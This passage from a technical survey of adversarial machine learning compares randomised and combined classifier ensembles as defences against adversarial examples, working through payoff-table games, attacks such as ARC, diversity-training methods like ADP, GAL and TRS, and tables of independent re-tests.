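A model that resists attacks can be a good or a bad surrogate. STG resisted most attacks on the loan data, and examples built on it did little damage to other models there. But the adversarially trained image networks in *Defense That Attacks* were good surrogates. Why a model is robust may matter more than how robust it is, but these experiments do not test that.

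For a defender choosing between two classifiers, the lowest figure outside the diagonal in each column matters more than the column's average, because it shows what an attacker could achieve with the best available surrogate. On loans, this figure is 6.5% for the forest and 10.2% for XGBoost, so neither is safe. The forest does better on phishing addresses, with 76.3% against 46.6% for XGBoost, but worse on intensive-care records, with 11.9% against 56.7%. The best surrogate for attacking the forest was different on each dataset (VIME, RLN and TabNet), so an attacker without access to the target would have had trouble choosing one.

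## Tests of choosing one model, or choosing at random among several

A defender who has measured several models under several attacks can use the model whose worst result is best, or keep several models and pick one at random to answer each query. An attacker facing this randomised ensemble has to choose a perturbation without knowing which model will receive it.

### The choice as a game

A payoff table makes the two options comparable. It has a row for each model and a column for each attack, and each cell gives the model's accuracy under that attack. The defender chooses a row, the attacker chooses a column, and the defender wants the highest accuracy that holds whatever the attacker does. The fixed-rule experiments of Alghuried and colleagues supply the entries for a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier:

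| Model | Time | Value | Sender | Receiver | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

A defender who can use only one of these models should choose nearest neighbours, which guarantees 0.83.

Suppose the defender uses the tree with probability p and nearest neighbours otherwise. The expected accuracy is 0.83 + 0.11p when the attacker changes the time and 0.96 − 0.27p when the attacker changes the value. Raising p increases the first and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.13/0.38, or about 0.34. Expected accuracy is then 0.868 under either change, 0.874 under a change of sender and 0.93 under a change of receiver. The mixture therefore guarantees an expected accuracy of about 0.87, almost four points more than nearest neighbours alone.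 This holds even if the attacker knows p, as long as they can't tell which model will answer.

The probabilities have to be right, because drawing each model half the time gives 0.825 under a change of value, slightly worse than using nearest neighbours for every query. Adding the random forest from the same experiments raises the guarantee by less than a tenth of a point, because the forest also falls to 0.69 when the value changes. No mixture can do better under an attack than its best member. On the second Ethereum dataset, new addresses left all three classifiers at 0.80, so any mixture of them would also have scored 0.80.

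With more models and attacks, the defender can find the probabilities by linear programming. If r(d, a) is the accuracy of model d under attack a, and λ(d) is the probability of drawing model d, the program makes the guarantee r* as large as possible subject to

Σ λ(d) r(d, a) ≥ r* for every attack a,

with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1.

The best mixture depends on whether the defender fills the payoff table with accuracy or phishing detection rates. The tree detects 88% of phishing when the attacker changes the time but only about 2% when the attacker changes the value, while nearest neighbours detects 62% and 98% respectively. The mixture that is best for accuracy detects 65% of phishing in its worst case. Lowering p, the probability of choosing the tree, to 0.30 raises this to 70%.

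These figures illustrate the method but don't predict how a real detector would perform. No attacker searched for the most damaging changes. The nearest-neighbour row also probably combines two versions of the classifier, because its accuracy on unaltered data differed between experiments.

The largest problem is that the attacker may change two features at once. Suppose that changing the time and the value together lowers each model to its score under its worst single change, 0.69 for the tree and 0.83 for nearest neighbours. The mixture then falls to 0.78, five points below nearest neighbours alone. Its advantage came from attacks that hurt only one model, and the combined change hurts both. A payoff table's guarantee covers only the attacks in its columns, and adding a column can only lower the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

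### Switching among neural networks

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied this kind of game to neural networks. The idea comes from moving target defence, a computer security practice in which a system keeps switching between configurations. In the game, the defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker learns them by probing the system before choosing an attack.

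The first test used three differently built networks for handwritten digits and an FGSM attack on each, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The second used six well-known networks for ImageNet photographs. The attacker had one universal perturbation for each network, a single pattern that fools the network when added to almost any image. In the third test, the digit networks had undergone adversarial training, and the attacker could also use Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack.

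This table gives the guaranteed accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published payoff tables:

| Test | Best single network | Equal probabilities | Best probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit networks | 11.6 | 24.5 | 29.2 |
| Six ImageNet networks | 22.2 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| Three adversarially trained digit networks | 80.0 | 76.7 | 84.0 |

Random switching nearly doubled the guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet, but the system still misclassified more than half of the images. On the adversarially trained networks, switching with equal probabilities was worse than using the best network alone, as in the Ethereum example. Switching with the best probabilities gained four points, but this means little because Sengupta and colleagues ran the strongest attack on only 20 images, and four points is less than one image.

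To explain why the gains were limited, they define the differential immunity of a set of networks. For each attack, let M be the percentage of images on which it fools the most vulnerable network, and m the percentage for the least vulnerable. The differential immunity is the smallest value of (M − m + 1)/(M + 1) over all attacks. It is close to 1 if every attack works on some network and fails completely on another. The digit networks scored 0.29, because the attack that fooled the convolutional network 88% of the time also fooled each of the others at least 63% of the time. The ImageNet networks scored 0.34.

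However, every attack in these tests targeted a single network. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises schemes that draw from three to six models known to the attacker, because one adversarial example might mislead all of them. Such an example would add a column to the payoff table with low figures in every row. The defender would not learn of it from differential immunity, which measures only how well the attacks already in the table transfer.

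### Why a mixture might beat any single classifier

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a more general game. The defender can choose any classifier with a continuous score, and the attacker can move each input by up to a fixed distance. The attacker receives a small penalty for each input it moves, or for the distance it moves them.

With such a cost, the game has no stable pair of deterministic choices. The best attack moves inputs near the classifier's boundary to the other side. The defender's best response is to relabel the region where those inputs arrive, but this creates a new boundary and a new best attack. Adversarial training follows the same cycle, so Pinot and colleagues conclude that it can never give a perfect defence.

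One proposed defense chooses at random between the original classifier and the one that best responds to the attack on it. In a small example, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, for a total of seven. With the random choice, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

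They prove that some mixture of this kind beats any given deterministic classifier. In the version of the theorem where the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each moved input, the defender must draw the original classifier with a probability greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only the other classifier then succeeds with a probability below λ, so its expected gain is smaller than the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the range of permitted probabilities narrows towards 1 and the mixture becomes almost the same as the original classifier. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who can perturb inputs without penalty.

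Pinot and colleagues tested the idea with two networks. They adversarially trained the first, then trained the second on adversarial examples built against the first. The ensemble used the second network for 20% of queries. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the ensemble's accuracy under PGD was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 0.83 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.58 to 0.56 on CIFAR-100.

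### When randomness is necessary

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give conditions under which a randomised ensemble beats every classifier in the set it draws from. With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier, possibly from outside that set, does at least as well as the ensemble.

For any ensemble that chooses among its models at random, some fixed rule does at least as well under attack. Let p(x) be the probability that the ensemble labels an input x as phishing. For a phishing input, the attacker looks for the perturbation that brings this probability to its lowest value, m, and the ensemble then makes an error with probability 1 − m. Compare a fixed rule that outputs phishing whenever p(x) is above a threshold t. The attacker can fool this rule if m is at or below t, which also happens with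 probability 1 − m when t is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for benign inputs. The ensemble's error rate is therefore the average of the error rates of all the threshold rules, and at least one of them must be as good as the average.

For the mixture of a tree (34%) and nearest neighbours (66%), only three such rules are possible. The defender can label a transaction as phishing if either model does, if nearest neighbours does, or only if both do. The argument assumes that the attacker picks the best perturbation for each input separately. In the Ethereum payoff table, the attacker applies one rule to every transaction, so a mixture may do better there than any deterministic rule.

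Randomness can be more useful when there are three or more classes. Suppose three equally common inputs, A, B and C, each belong to a different class. The attacker can move any two to a shared point, but cannot move all three to the same point. A deterministic classifier must give each shared point one label, so it can protect only one of the three inputs, and its robust accuracy is 1/3. A randomised classifier can choose evenly between the two possible labels at each shared point. Every input then gets the right label at least half the time, so robust accuracy rises to 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) uses graph theory to analyse problems with many classes and discrete data, and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role. This result concerns the best possible classifiers, and does not show that the mixtures researchers have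 trained achieve such gains.

### A stronger attack on randomised ensembles

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) tested whether the gains Pinot and colleagues reported were real. Pinot and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, which used both networks and their selection probabilities to follow the gradient of the average loss. This is the standard way to attack a random defence, but it can miss adversarial examples.

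Suppose a defender draws one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. One makes an error if the input moves more than 0.9 to the right, and the other if it moves more than 0.9 upwards. The attacker has an L2 budget of 1. Moving the input by 1 to the right fools one classifier, so it succeeds half the time. The average gradient points diagonally, so an attack that follows it moves the input 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, and fools neither. If the classifiers' gradients pointed in opposite directions, they could cancel out, and the attack would not move the input at all.

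Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, considers the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender draws most often. For each one, it estimates the smallest perturbation that would fool that classifier, combines it with the perturbation found so far, and scales the result to fit the budget. It rejects any change that would raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that when two-class linear classifiers all classify an input correctly, ARC will find a perturbation within the budget that fools at least one of them, if such a perturbation exists.

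They repeated the training method of Pinot and colleagues with several networks and datasets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent against attacks that change each pixel by up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Adversarially trained network alone | Ensemble, average-loss attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
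| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every row, the ensemble appears more robust than the single network under the average-loss attack but is less robust under ARC. Giving the average-loss attack ten random starting points did not strengthen it. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 ensemble's measured robustness was 63.0% against this version, higher than against the ordinary one, because the attack kept the perturbation with the highest average loss instead of the one that caused the most errors.

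Simple arithmetic could have shown, without a new attack, that the average-loss result of 61.1% was at least ten points too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ensembles used the adversarially trained network for about 90% of queries. An attacker who targets only that network reduces its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.7%. Even if the other network then classified every image correctly, the ensemble's accuracy would be at most 0.9 × 45.7 + 0.1 × 100 = 51.1%.

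The same check applies to an L2 attack that Pinot and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. A single adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 0.35 under this attack. A mixture that used an equally robust network 80% of the time therefore could not exceed 0.48, but they reported 0.53.

With this training method, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the ensemble was always most robust when it used the adversarially trained network for every query. They varied the probability of choosing each network and used ARC throughout, so this result doesn't depend on the table's possibly unfair comparison, which uses PGD on the single network and ARC on the ensemble.

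They also tested DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each of three networks kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples built on the others, but almost none on its own. Based on a payoff table of these attacks, choosing among the three with equal probability should give about 58% accuracy, since two of them would usually be right. ARC reduced accuracy to 14.9%. Although attacks on one DVERGE network rarely transferred to another, a single perturbation designed to fool several of them often succeeded. Low transfer between models is therefore poor evidence that a mixture will be robust.

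ARC may not be the strongest attack either. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) argues from the geometry of the problem that a good attack on a mixture should have two properties, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks don't have both. It proposes the lattice climber attack, which has guarantees for binary linear classifiers. The ARC results are therefore upper limits on the ensembles' robust accuracy.

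### How weak a partner can be

In a later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag ask when a randomised ensemble is worth using. For two models, this depends partly on how much weaker one is than the other.

Suppose that an attacker can fool the stronger model on a share η₁ of inputs and the weaker one on a larger share η₂. The defender draws the stronger model with a probability α of at least one half. The ensemble does best if no single perturbation fools both models, and if the weaker model is vulnerable on every input where the stronger one is. The attacker then aims at the stronger model on a share η₁ of the inputs, and at the weaker one on the remaining η₂ − η₁. The ensemble's error rate is

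αη₁ + (1 − α)(η₂ − η₁),

which is lower than η₁ only if η₂ is less than 2η₁. Drawing the weaker model more often than the stronger one does not relax this condition.

If one model errs on 30% of inputs under attack and another errs on 60% or more, choosing between them at random therefore cannot improve on using the first alone. If the two models are equally vulnerable, random choice can at most halve the error rate. Both limits assume the conditions most favourable to the ensemble, and perturbations that fool both models reduce the benefit.

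The condition excludes fewer partners when the stronger model also errs often under attack. If it errs on more than half of the inputs, even a partner that the attacker can always fool might help. Three of the five adversarially trained networks in the table of ARC results erred that often, so the size of η₂ alone did not rule out a gain for them.

### A mixture of different defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, built a payoff table that included some joint attacks. Their defender could draw from seven defences on CIFAR-10. Two alter the image at random before classifying it. Two are adversarially trained networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Two are spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, with no special defence added. The last perturbs each image against one network before another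 classifies it.

The attacker could use the best available attack on each defence or a joint attack on any pair, with changes of about 8/255 per pixel. Rathbun and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial images for each attack, used 800 to calculate the payoffs and tested the resulting mixture on the other 200. The table shows the five defences in the mixture.

| Defence | Lowest accuracy under any attack | Probability of being drawn |
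|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 45% | 36.5% |
| Spiking network converted from an ordinary one | 0% | 27.0% |
| Random transformations, stronger version | 17% | 23.6% |
| Spiking network trained directly | 1% | 9.4% |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 28.5% | 3.5% |

The mixture's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 56.4%, compared with 51.6% for choosing among all seven defences with equal probability and 45% for the ResNet alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 22.4%, 18.3% and 11%. Rathbun and colleagues also report accuracies of 63% and 82% on CIFAR-10, but those systems had several models vote, and the one that reached 82% could also reject an image as adversarial.

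The mixture used one network for more than a quarter of queries, even though that network's worst-case accuracy was 0%. The network was useful because the attacker had trouble fooling it and the ResNet at the same time. Attacking the two together left the ResNet with an accuracy of 73.5% instead of 45%. Attacks on other defences usually left the network itself with an accuracy of 55% to 80%.

The guarantee therefore depends on how good the joint attacks were. They covered only two defences at a time, while the mixture used five. Rathbun and colleagues explain that attacking more models together took a lot of computation and that their method did not work well on more than two. When they attacked three undefended networks together, the networks still classified 63%, 32% and 46% of the images correctly. Undefended networks are normally easy to fool, so the attack was probably weak. It also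 follows a weighted combination of the models' gradients, much like the method that gave misleading results in earlier tests, although it adjusts the weights during the attack.

Going by the published figures, if an attacker could find perturbations that hurt all five defences at once, each as much as the worst attack on it does, the mixture's accuracy would be 21.5%, less than half of what the ResNet achieves alone. The true figure may be well above this, because a single perturbation may not be able to do that much damage to such different models. Re-testing with an attack like ARC, adapted to the random transformations and spiking networks, would narrow the range.

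The payoff tables support choosing dissimilar models. Attacks on the adversarially trained transformer cut the accuracy of the image-perturbing defence, which also relies on a transformer, to 21.7%. The attacker's best strategy in the game used only joint attacks on defences with different architectures.

### Costs of random choice in use

Random choice is much weaker if the attacker can try again, because the defender draws a new model for each query. Suppose a fraudster finds a transaction that fools the tree but not nearest neighbours, and the defender draws the tree 34% of the time. A single attempt has a 34% chance of success, but five attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. The defender could instead assign each account a permanent model, but the fraudster could then use harmless queries to work out which model it was and attack that one directly.

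Repeated queries can also reveal that the defender uses several models. If the same input gets different labels, the attacker learns that there is more than one model, and the label frequencies indicate how often the defender draws each one. Knowing these probabilities doesn't weaken the guarantee in the payoff table. But with enough answers, an attacker may be able to train copies of the models and build joint attacks that the table left out. The defender must also keep each draw secret. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that the draw doesn't depend on the input and that no attacker can influence it.

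Whether a mixture lowers accuracy on unaltered images depends on which model it replaces. The best ImageNet mixture in MTDeep would be 91.7% accurate on these images, compared with 95.5% for its most accurate network. Rathbun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 mixture was 86% accurate, better than the adversarially trained ResNet (82%) but worse than the most accurate defence (98%). Sengupta and colleagues handle this trade-off by estimating what share of queries will be attacks. Their program then maximises the average accuracy over attacked and ordinary queries, and uses only the most accurate network if the estimated share is zero.

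A randomised ensemble takes little computation to run because only one model processes each query, although the defender has to train, store and maintain all of them. Lower computation is the main practical reason to prefer a random draw to a vote, which runs every model on every input.

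## Tests of combining models in one prediction

A perturbation has to fool most of the models at once to defeat a vote. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that, for two classes, some fixed way of combining the models' answers is at least as robust as drawing one model at random. How much a combination improves on its best member depends on how often the members fail together.

### The arithmetic of a vote

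Suppose an attack causes each of three models to misclassify 30% of inputs, and the defender outputs the majority label. With two classes, the vote is wrong whenever at least two models are wrong. If the models fail independently, the vote is wrong on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of inputs. If all three fail on the same inputs, it is wrong on 30%, and if no two ever fail on the same input, it is never wrong. The vote is wrong most often when exactly two models fail each time. Out of 100 inputs, the 90 individual failures then form 45 pairs, so the vote is wrong on 45%.

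| Error rate of each model | Least possible overlap | Independent failures | Identical failures | Failures in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 0% | 21.6% | 30% | 45% |
| 60% | 40% | 64.8% | 60% | 90% |

Picking one model at random would give the error rate in the first column, whatever the pattern of failures. Once each model fails on more than half of the inputs, a majority vote does worse than the individual models even if their failures are independent.

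Independent failures are a reasonable first assumption for random faults but not for an attack, because the attacker chooses the perturbation to change the majority vote. With three models, the attacker needs to fool only the two that are easiest to fool on each input. If the models are linear, their boundaries all lie at a distance of 1 from the input, and their weight vectors are parallel, a perturbation with an L2 length of 1 fools all three. If the vectors are perpendicular instead, fooling two models requires a length of √2 (about 1.41). With five perpendicular models, the attacker must fool three, which requires a length of √3 (about 1.73). These gains are useful but not large, considering that the models have nothing in common.

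Under an L∞ budget, which limits the largest change to any pixel, the gain from combining models can disappear. If each model relies on its own set of pixels, the attacker can change all the sets at once without changing any pixel more than is needed to fool one model.

Many ensembles average the members' probabilities instead of counting votes, so an attacker can succeed by fooling one model thoroughly. If three models put the probability of phishing at 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, a majority vote outputs phishing, but the average is 0.42 and the output is benign. Similarly, faking one trait can defeat a biometric system that combines several, such as a face and a fingerprint. In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) found no clear evidence for the common argument that an attacker must evade several classifiers to defeat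 an ensemble, and cited a study in which faking a single trait defeated such a biometric system.

### How averaging spreads weight over features

Biggio and colleagues proposed a different reason for combining models, which applies to attacks that change a few features. The average of several linear scores is also a linear score, and each of its weights is the average of the models' weights for that feature. If the models rely on different features, no single feature dominates the average score.

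Suppose a spam filter checks for three words, with xᵢ = 1 if word i is present and 0 otherwise, and labels an email as spam when its score is positive. After training on all three words, it relies mostly on the first, with the score 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 1. An email with all three words scores 1.4, and removing the first word lowers this to −0.6. If three filters are instead trained on one word each, with scores of 2xᵢ − 1, their average is (2/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 1. The same email then scores 1, and still scores 1/3 after the spammer removes any one word, so the spammer has to remove two. However, the averaged filter misses unaltered spam that contains only the first word, which the original filter catches.

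Two standard methods produce such members. Bagging trains each one on a random resample of the training data, and the random subspace method uses a random subset of the features. For linear classifiers, neither method adds computation when the filter is in use, because the defender can average the members' weights once and store the result.

Biggio and colleagues tested both on a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007. They built one set of filters that used the presence or absence of 20,000 words, and another that combined the 549 yes-or-no tests of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter. They measured how evenly each classifier spread its weights, on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one feature) to 1 (equal weights). The filter in the example above would score 0.25 and its averaged version 1. The table gives this measure for single classifiers and for ensembles of 20, with the range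 over different resample or subset sizes.

| | Words, logistic regression | Words, SVM | SpamAssassin, logistic regression | SpamAssassin, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Bagging | 0.34–0.35 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Random subspaces | 0.34 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.23–0.29 | 0.21–0.43 |

Biggio and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the weights and changed the most damaging features first. Bagging always made the word filters more robust but did little for SpamAssassin. Random subspaces helped SpamAssassin in almost every case but helped the word filters only slightly or not at all. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this is because nine of SpamAssassin's tests, which report the output of its own text classifier, are far more informative than the rest. A model trained on a random subset of the tests may lack most of those nine,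 so it has to give weight to other tests. Bagging resamples the emails instead, so every model can still use all nine.

Models with more even weights were usually more robust. The one exception was the word-based SVM, where random subspaces spread the weights slightly more evenly but never improved robustness. SpamAssassin's developers, who adjust its weights by hand to resist attack, had already reached an evenness of 0.60, higher than that of any ensemble.

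Combining models brought modest gains. With logistic regression on words, an attacker who knew the weights could do serious damage by changing fewer than 20 of the 20,000 words, whether the target was a single classifier or an ensemble. The attacker's knowledge mattered more than combining models. An attacker with a partly wrong ranking of the words needed over 60 changes to do the same damage, and one with no ranking needed over 400.

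### Training for the loss of a feature

Averaging spreads the weights as a side effect. Globerson and Roweis instead built the loss of features into training. Their method assumes that an adversary will set up to K features of each example to zero, choosing the ones that do most harm. An ordinary SVM penalises an example by max(0, 1 − y·s), where s is its score and y its label, +1 or −1. The modified penalty is

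max(0, 1 − y·s + the sum of the K largest values of y·wⱼxⱼ).

The added sum is the support that the example would lose if its K most helpful features disappeared.

In the three-word example, the original filter scores 1.4 on the email with all three words and the averaged filter scores 1, so the ordinary penalty is zero for both and favours neither. With K = 1, the scores fall to −0.6 and 1/3 and the penalties rise to 1.6 and 0.67, so training now favours the averaged filter's even weights.

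The problem remains a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly, but it has a separate set of variables for every training example. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features. They trained on 50 images of each digit and tested pairs of digits that are hard for an SVM to separate, deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels. As more pixels were deleted, their method's error rate rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's. On a public spam collection with 57 terms, the method did better than the SVM even when no terms were missing. On a second collection, from one author's mailbox, it did better for up to 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always predicting the more common class.

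These tests removed features at random, although the classifier was trained for worst-case deletions. The team also chose K for each number of deletions using examples with that many deletions, which a defender facing an unknown attacker couldn't do. The method covers only deletion, so it gives no guarantee against a spammer who adds innocent words. Its advantage over bagging is that K defines exactly which attack the classifier is trained to withstand.

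### Training networks to disagree about wrong answers

Averaging the weights of separate neural networks makes no sense, so researchers have tried to make an ensemble's members fail on different perturbations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains networks to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong labels.

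For each training image, ADP drops the correct label from each network's output and scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

D = det(MᵀM).

The diversity D is 1 when the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 when two of them are identical. For two networks, it equals 1 minus the squared cosine between their vectors. Training minimises the usual classification losses minus α·H and minus β·log D, where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction (how spread out it is), so it rewards both entropy and diversity.

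The entropy term is necessary because a perfectly confident network gives wrong labels no probability, so there are no differences between networks to encourage. With ten classes, three networks and Pang and colleagues' setting of α = 2, their formula gives an ideal confidence of about 59% in the correct label. Each network divides the other 41% among a different set of three wrong labels. A perturbation that pushes one network toward one of its three wrong labels should then affect the other networks less.

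ADP cannot make the members differ in a detector that only separates phishing from benign transactions. Each input has a single wrong label, so all the vectors are identical and D is zero.

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues attacked ensembles of three networks with ten steps of PGD. At a budget of 0.02 per pixel, about 5/255, the ADP ensemble kept 30.4% accuracy and an ordinary ensemble kept 6.6%. The ADP ensemble was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, although its individual networks were less accurate, and it took only about 10% longer to train. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if ADP really reduces transfer, attacks built on a copy of the ensemble should fail too, and that the original tests did not include the adaptive version of such an attack.

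### Training gradients to point in different directions

The gradient analysis of transfer suggests a more direct approach. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise members whose loss gradients align. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

where the sum covers every pair of members a and b, and gₐ and g_b are their loss gradients at the same image. The exponential makes the most closely aligned pair count most. Five networks form ten pairs, so GAL is 3.3 if all their gradients are identical and 2.3 if they are all perpendicular.

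Kariyappa and Qureshi ideally want a cosine of −1 between the models' loss gradients, so that any step that harms one model helps the other. Three or more models can't all have a cosine of −1 with each other. Among five, at least one pair must have a cosine of −0.25 or more. Two linear classifiers that label the same data perfectly can't have opposite weights, so a cosine of −1 is possible only locally, for models with curved boundaries.

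They tested the method only against transfer attacks, the threat they set out to stop. The attacker knew the training data and the architecture, and built attacks on a separate ensemble of five networks. The same experiments included ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues published in 2018. That method trains a model on adversarial examples built against other, fixed models. Despite the method's name, a single model can make the prediction.

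Other models supply the training attacks because a network that supplies its own can weaken them by making its gradient useless. That would lower the training loss without removing any adversarial examples. The other models are fixed, so their attacks stay equally strong whatever the new network learns. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes this approach as decoupling the attacks from the model in training.

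The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks. The last two columns show the lowest accuracy across five transfer attacks.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

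Ensemble adversarial training did better than GAL at both budgets and lost less accuracy on unaltered images. But the test favoured it, because the fixed model that supplied the training attacks had the same architecture as the attacker's models. Part of GAL's gain may also come from training on noisy images rather than from gradient alignment. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the GAL ensembles on noisy copies of the images as well as the originals, and they do not mention doing the same for the ordinary ensembles. They also do not mention an attacker who trains the surrogate with GAL, which someone who knew about the defence could do.

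### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) gives a mathematical account of what else an ensemble needs. TRS stands for "transferability reduced smooth", the name of its training method. The argument starts from two models whose gradients have a cosine of S. Let u and v be the gradients scaled to length 1, and δ a perturbation of length ε. Then

δ·u + δ·v ≤ ε‖u + v‖ = ε√(2 + 2S).

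Therefore, at least one of the two products on the left is at most ε√((1 + S)/2). If the gradients are perpendicular, S is zero, so for at least one of the models the perturbation has at most 1/√2, or about 71%, of the effect of a direct attack. This is the same factor of √2 as in the example with three linear models.

The calculation assumes that the gradients stay the same along the whole perturbation. If they turn quickly, two models can have perpendicular gradients at the image and nearly the same boundary a short distance away. *TRS* measures this by β, the fastest rate at which either model's gradient changes. For attacks that aim at one particular wrong label, it proves that the probability of transfer is at most

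(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, B is the greatest length of either gradient, and S is the highest cosine at any input. The quantity ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on any unaltered input, so it is large when that label always starts out unlikely.

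Suppose that ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 5, εB = 2 and βε² = 0.5. The limit on transfer is 40% when the models' gradients point in the same direction and 18% when they are perpendicular. If the models are less smooth and βε² is 1.5, the limit for perpendicular gradients rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound uses the worst value over all inputs for every quantity except the two average losses, so it is probably too loose to give a useful number for a real network. It is still useful because it shows that curvature can cancel the benefit of diversity.

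The TRS loss therefore has two parts for each pair of networks. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. Taking the absolute value pushes the gradients to be perpendicular rather than opposite, because *TRS* describes opposite gradients as contradictory behaviour, not useful diversity. The second part is the largest combined gradient length, ‖∇ℓ₁‖ + ‖∇ℓ₂‖, at any point within a small distance of the training image. Finding that point takes a search much like the one in adversarial training.

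*TRS* also compares its method with earlier ones, including DVERGE, published in 2020. DVERGE builds images that carry one member's brittle patterns and trains the other members to classify them correctly. Each member's loss is a sum of ordinary classification losses on images perturbed against the other members. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02.

| Method | FGSM, one step | PGD, 50 steps |
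|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 15.1% |

Under FGSM, a one-step attack, TRS ranks fourth out of five, behind an ensemble whose only defense is perpendicular gradients. Under PGD, that ensemble misclassifies every image, even at half the budget. Its apparent strength against FGSM came from gradient masking, so a researcher who tested only with FGSM would have wrongly concluded that smoothness was harmful.

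A third variant combined perpendicular gradients with a penalty on gradient length only at each training image, without searching the area around it. It kept 15.7% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, compared with 50.5% for the full TRS method, so most of the improvement came from smoothing the area around each image. The main comparison doesn't include an ensemble trained with smoothing alone, so it doesn't show how much diversity adds to networks that are already smooth.

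### Claims and re-tests

Tests by people other than a defence's inventors have repeatedly given much lower figures than the inventors reported. The table shows both. For ADP and GAL, the later figures come from *TRS*, which promotes a rival method.

| Defence and dataset | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, CIFAR-10, budget 0.01 | 48.4% (10-step PGD) | 9.0% (50-step PGD) |
| ADP, CIFAR-10, budget 0.02 | 30.4% (10-step PGD) | 0.1% (50-step PGD) |
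| GAL, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% (transfer, budget 0.03) | 0.6% (direct, budget 0.02) |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 61.8% (AutoAttack) | 10.9% (adaptive) |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100, budget 8/255 | 47.9% (AutoAttack) | 13.6% (adaptive) |

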